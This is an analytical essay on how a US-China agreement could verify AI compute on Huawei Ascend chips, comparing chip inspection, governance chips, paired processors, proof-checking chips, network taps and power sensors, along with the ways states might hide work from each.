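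Relations between the two governments have been better on AI safety. After Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two countries agreed to begin talks on AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that they were also making progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry listed keeping AI under human control among the aims of its draft export controls.

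The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). None of the reported terms covers chip inspection. An incident channel requires a government to share only what it chooses to, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into a chip factory.

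### Whether American chips would face the same inspection

China would almost certainly insist on inspecting American chips in return. MacArthur and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a state is less likely to obstruct inspectors if its own inspectors will soon make a similar visit. Either state can also reject any inspection equipment design that does not meet its needs.

American inspectors would want to know that the agreed control in an Ascend chip works, while the CAC wanted to know that the H20 had no secret control. Brotz's test, that equipment should do what the parties agreed and nothing more, covers both concerns. Inspecting the H20 against that test could have given the CAC much better evidence than Nvidia's assurances did.

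American companies have let the Chinese government examine their technology before. In 2003, Microsoft agreed to let the government review the source code of Windows. But the Chip Security Act would make such trust harder to build if it put American tracking functions into exported chips without China's consent. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author has no legal background, the version that a House committee passed in March would also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site as a security measure. Rehman rightly objects that buyers could move chips before an audit unless it came at random or at very short notice.

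When the United States put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, Congress barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the country to laboratories abroad. It also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress set the same conditions for chips, China would probably copy them. Each country would then have to take apart its own sampled chips at home while the other's staff watched, and the inspecting state would lose its best independent check, which is analyzing the chips in its own laboratories.

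Under equal rules, China's inspectors would also have more work, because they would have to review chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other American designers. Most of these chips are more advanced than Huawei's, so the United States would have more valuable designs to protect, while China would be more worried about revealing how SMIC makes chips without the best foreign equipment.

Equal access for factory inspections would be especially difficult to arrange, because TSMC makes most advanced American chips in Taiwan. The United States can't admit Chinese inspectors to a Taiwanese factory, and Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to refuse them. TSMC also makes some chips for Nvidia in Arizona, so the United States could open that site to them. For chips made in Taiwan, China might have to accept larger random samples of finished chips instead of factory visits, and it could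 then demand the same terms for SMIC.

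## Relying on less of the inspected state's silicon

Design reviews, factory visits and teardowns are all meant to make an Ascend chip trustworthy enough to report on itself. Researchers disagree about whether that is a sensible aim. The alternative is to put the governance feature somewhere easier to check and assume that the AI chip's own reports could be false.

### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

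In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya urges researchers to put much less effort into advanced processors that two rival states could both trust. Nobody can prove that a chip contains no hidden change, and some changes affect only the chemicals implanted in the silicon, which ordinary microscope images don't show. Even a perfect chip would depend on other chips that inspectors would have to verify too. Reading data from an optical fibre, for example, requires a transceiver with its own complicated signal processor, and securing that processor's supply chain takes years even when only one state has to trust the result. Cankaya also points to the poor record of trusted electronics in nuclear arms control.

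Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about manufacturing than Cankaya is. They think the layers of factory oversight are independent enough that even an imperfect version would probably keep production from being the weakest link. But a factory can be harder to attack than a chip in a data centre and still not be secure. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because Aarne and Petrie mainly have a small security processor in mind, while Cankaya is writing about general-purpose processors and AI chips.

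Baker and colleagues call the problems severe because the same chip has to do the AI work and check it. Better security can slow the chip or delay its release. But they think solutions may exist, since laboratories already take chips apart and key revocation is routine. They suggest states could start with methods that are closer to ready and add features inside the AI chip later.

Cankaya seems right about the main AI die, but the case against a small, simple chip is much weaker. A laboratory can spend weeks looking for subtle changes in a one-square-millimetre module, but hardly in a whole AI die. Cankaya's draft also holds silicon to a stricter standard than the rest of the system, where it accepts imperfect monitoring because a state that needs to stay hidden can't risk discovery. Fear of discovery should also make a state reluctant to print a trojan into half a million chips that its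 rival may take apart years later, though it would do less to deter a plausible bug, which the state could call a mistake.

### A separate governance chip

Petrie and colleagues proposed placing a second processor, a governance chip, between each AI chip and the outside world. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build one. In the strongest design, called an interlock, the AI chip's data passes through the governance chip, which can measure, encrypt or block it without relying on the AI chip's own reports. The interlock could replace the server's network card, and a third party might be able to build it. A weaker version plugs into a spare slot and reads the AI chip's memory, but the components in between could supply false readings.

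A governance chip can use an older manufacturing process than the AI chip, which makes it easier to image. In Puschner and colleagues' test, the only misses were on the most advanced chip, made at 28 nm. The inspecting state could even make the governance chip, although the inspected state would then want to take samples apart.

Chips made with an older process are slower. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between servers runs at around 100 gigabytes a second. A governance chip running at 500 million clock ticks a second would have to handle 200 bytes per tick, which is demanding but possible with many simple circuits working in parallel. The links between individual AI chips, and between a chip and its memory, carry a terabyte a second or more. To handle that traffic, the governance chip would have to process at least 2,000 bytes per tick, on connections that are often proprietary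 or sealed inside the package.

A governance chip at the network card therefore misses anything that stays inside the server. An AI chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can compute for a long time without sending data out, and so can several chips linked directly to each other. This matters more for secretly running a finished model that fits in one server than for a large training run, whose thousands of chips must constantly exchange data. A power meter could show that a supposedly idle chip is working. Inspectors would also have to X-ray the board and trace its connections, in case the AI chip can send data out another way, such as through an undeclared port or a radio.

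Building the governance processor into the AI chip would make the processor harder to remove. It would also stop the factory from secretly setting aside some chips before the processor is added, because both would come from the same masks. But the processor would then be made in the AI chip's advanced process, so it would no longer be easy to image.

It would also take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. The estimate for displacing old chips is based on Nvidia's sales, but Huawei's shortage of chips could keep its older ones in use for longer. A retrofitted governance chip avoids most of this wait, but needs a sealed enclosure so that nobody can detach it.

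Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and perhaps 20% with strong political backing. For a $20,000 Ascend chip, that is $200 to $400, $1,000 and $4,000 respectively. Nobody has yet shown that a secure version can be built for that much extra.

### Two processors that must agree

If neither state will accept a governance chip from the other, the device could contain one from each. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors built to the same specification and having the device lock itself unless their outputs match. Each state then only has to trust its own processor. If the Chinese processor undercounts, its output won't match the American one's and the device will lock. The American processor can't leak a secret either, because the Chinese one won't produce the same message.

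Both still have to trust whatever compares the outputs, but the circuit for this can be very simple. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes 64 gates to check the pairs of bits and 63 more to combine the results. Inspectors could build it from parts large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. The enclosure around it is harder to trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc.

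The private key needs similar treatment, because if both processors held the whole key, either maker could keep a copy. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, describe a way to split it. The two chips choose secret numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂, and each calculates a public value:

*Y*₁ = *x*₁ × *G* and *Y*₂ = *x*₂ × *G*

*G* is an agreed point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which this multiplication is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The joint public key is

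*Y* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × *G*

The chips can sign a message together without either obtaining *x*₁ + *x*₂. Each chip commits to its public value with a hash before revealing it, as the two states do when they draw sample chips. Even if Huawei kept a copy of its chip's share, it couldn't forge a signature without the other chip's share.

Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 secure chips and found that their key-splitting scheme added less than 1% to the computation for signing and decryption. This is good evidence that splitting a key is practical, but it doesn't show that paired processors can supervise AI work. The prototype also still relied on a trusted operator to set it up and choose the chips.

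They also give a formula for how likely a group of *k* chips is to be secure, if each has a probability *p* of being compromised:

probability of being secure = 1 − *p*^*k*

With *p* = 10% and three chips, the result is 99.9%. But this assumes that the chips are compromised independently, so three chips from companies that answer to one government should count as one.

If the device locks whenever the outputs differ, either state could stop its rival's AI chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. This is the foreign off-switch that China fears. The states could let the AI chip keep running while they investigate, but then the processors would report violations without preventing them.

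A second processor doesn't help if the AI chip reports the same false count of operations to both. Both processors should therefore measure the data on the wires directly, and inspectors need to check that no data bypasses those wires. Work that never leaves the AI chip stays hidden, as it does with a single governance chip. In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplicating the processor raises security costs from 5% to 10%.

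### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Suppose an untrusted AI chip multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with *N* rows and columns, and reports the result *C*. A trusted chip can pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

*C* × *r* = *A* × (*B* × *r*)

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The AI chip needs about 2*N*³ operations for the multiplication, while the trusted chip needs about 6*N*² for the test. With *N* = 16,384, the AI chip does 8.8 trillion operations and the trusted chip does 1.6 billion, about 5,500 times fewer. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in the 1970s. The test is simplest with exact whole numbers, but AI chips round their results, so a practical version has to allow for small errors.

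*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for two chips that together do this for longer calculations. An ASIC is a chip made for one purpose. The fast chip comes from an untrusted factory, and the slow one from a trusted factory with much older technology. The slow chip sends the fast one unpredictable queries about each layer of the calculation, and rejects the result if the answers are inconsistent. For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations, a false result has less than a one in a thousand trillion chance of passing, whatever the factory has hidden in the fast chip.

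The overhead is much less attractive. Wahby and colleagues assumed a 7 nm process for the fast chip and a 350 nm process for the trusted one, and compared the pair with a 350 nm chip that does the whole calculation itself. The pair was two to three times more efficient on large number-theoretic transforms (relatives of the Fourier transform used in signal processing) and about twice as efficient on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve calculations. But it was still orders of magnitude less efficient than the fast chip without any checks.

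Checking used most of the energy. For a transform of 1,024 points, the trusted chip used about 2,700 microjoules and the fast chip about 16. These figures come from circuit design software and simulation, since nobody manufactured the chips. They also leave out the work of preparing data for the trusted chip in advance, as *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* points out. Wahby and colleagues expected to reuse that preparation across thousands of devices, but a device making 10,000 checks a second would use up most of a 10-terabyte drive of prepared data every day.

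Newer proof systems can handle language models. According to Cankaya's draft, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is far too slow to prove every request, but inspectors could check a random sample. In Cankaya's example, 100 GPUs produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeds, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the sampled workload breaks the rules. Cankaya expects a proof for a model 100 times larger to require only ten times as much computation, but this extrapolates a trend far beyond any model tested.

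Correct proofs also don't show what else the chip did. If the chip can finish its declared work in half the time the inspected state says it needs, the state can use the other half for something forbidden, and every proof will still pass. To detect this, inspectors would have to work out the chip's real speed from timed tests and images of its arithmetic units, then compare its power use with the declared work.

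### Monitoring from outside the chip

Cankaya prefers to monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device placed where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and have the matching data checked in a secure facility, without seeing it themselves.

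The inspected state doesn't have to trust the device either. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the device's output, so the operator can recalculate each hash and confirm that nothing else went out. The device also rewrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, and alters the packet's timing. Both states contribute to any random numbers it needs.

Even if the AI chip reports false information, a tap can still show what passed through the cables, and a power sensor can show how much electricity the chip used. Neither shows directly what the chip computed. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device keeps the results of hidden work from getting out but doesn't stop the work from being done.

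A state might try to get results past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry around 30 tokens of text a second. Taps would therefore be very good at stopping someone from removing a secretly trained model, but much worse at stopping them from asking a hidden model short questions.

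Power sensors have a different weakness, which is that inspectors must know how much power the declared work should use. If they could predict the power use of DeepSeek's planned site, with its 160,000 Ascend chips, to within 5%, they could still miss hidden work equal to 8,000 chips. Baker and colleagues would count that as large-scale use if it went on for months. If Huawei had also overstated the energy each operation needs, and the real figure was 20% lower, the site could do 25% more work on the same electricity, equal to another 40,000 chips. Inspectors would have to measure the chip's efficiency in their own laboratory, using programs they had written or tuned themselves.

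External monitoring also gives inspectors new things to check:

- Every cable, wall and power line, in case data can get around the tap.
- The splitters and sensors, which either state might have altered. Baker and colleagues warn that sensors could conceal tools for spying or sabotage.
- The storage that holds the original data. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps deep inside a cluster could record only samples.
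- The computers that re-run sampled work to see whether it gives the declared results.

For the last of these, Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. In each cluster, a simple trusted chip would give a fast untrusted chip the inputs but not the declared answer, so the fast chip couldn't pass the test by copying it.

Re-running work is easiest if it gives exactly the same result each time, which is difficult when different chips do their rounding in different orders. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 4B, exactly in software. A commenter on the draft had argued that exact repetition would mean freezing all the software in a data centre. The commenter conceded the point for running finished models but still thought training would be much harder, and Cankaya's reply didn't resolve that. Baker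 and colleagues report one expert's warning that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using it. Even so, emulating one request in 1.6 million, as in Cankaya's example with 100 GPUs, would add only about 0.6% to the cost of the original work.

Inspectors can also look for spare memory, which hidden work would need. They fill the memory they know about with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server should read its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching the data from another machine takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. The British firm Amodo Design has begun experiments on wiping memory in this way, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. An AI chip with undeclared memory could still pass this test, so inspectors would need to X-ray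 the package to count the memory stacks.

Much of the rest has not been built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. The closest device so far is a reprogrammed commercial network switch that removes hidden messages from packets, but it was not designed for use between two rival states.

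### Comparing the options

With all of these designs, inspectors still need to know how fast and efficient the AI chip is, how much memory it has and whether it has another way to communicate. But answering these questions is much easier than proving that tens of billions of transistors contain no backdoor.

| Option | Silicon that must be trusted | Added cost | Time to deploy | What could still go wrong |
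|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance processor built into the AI chip | The processor and its connections | No reliable estimate | 3.7 to 7.9 years | A bypass elsewhere on the die |
| Separate governance chip | The governance chip | Goal of about 1% to 5% | Sooner if retrofitted; the designers aimed for 2027 | Work that stays inside the server |
| Paired processors | Each state's own processor, plus a shared comparator | 10% instead of 5%, in one example | No published estimate | Work that stays inside the server, or deliberate shutdowns |
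| Chip that checks proofs | The slow checking chip | Orders of magnitude more than unchecked work | Still at the research stage | Extra work that nobody declared |
| Network taps | Each state's own checking equipment | Goal of under 10%, ideally under 1% | Months for a demonstration device | Hidden work with very small outputs |
| Power sensors | The sensors and the computers that analyse them | Depends on whether there is one per chip or one per rack | No published estimate | Work within the margin of error, or a chip more efficient than declared |

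For Ascend chips already in data centres, the realistic choices are taps, sensors and perhaps a retrofitted governance chip. Taps and power sensors work well together because hidden computation uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. A separate governance chip would suit later generations, particularly if Huawei agreed to leave a standard place for it on the board. Paired processors make sense if the two states can't agree on who should make that chip. Proofs are best used only for small samples of declared work.

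The most useful experiment would be to challenge a skilled team to run a hidden model on a few servers of Ascend chips and get its answers out while taps and power sensors monitor the servers. Cankaya lists a test like this among the open problems. It wouldn't require Huawei's design files, and it could start with Nvidia chips while researchers worked out how to obtain Ascend ones.
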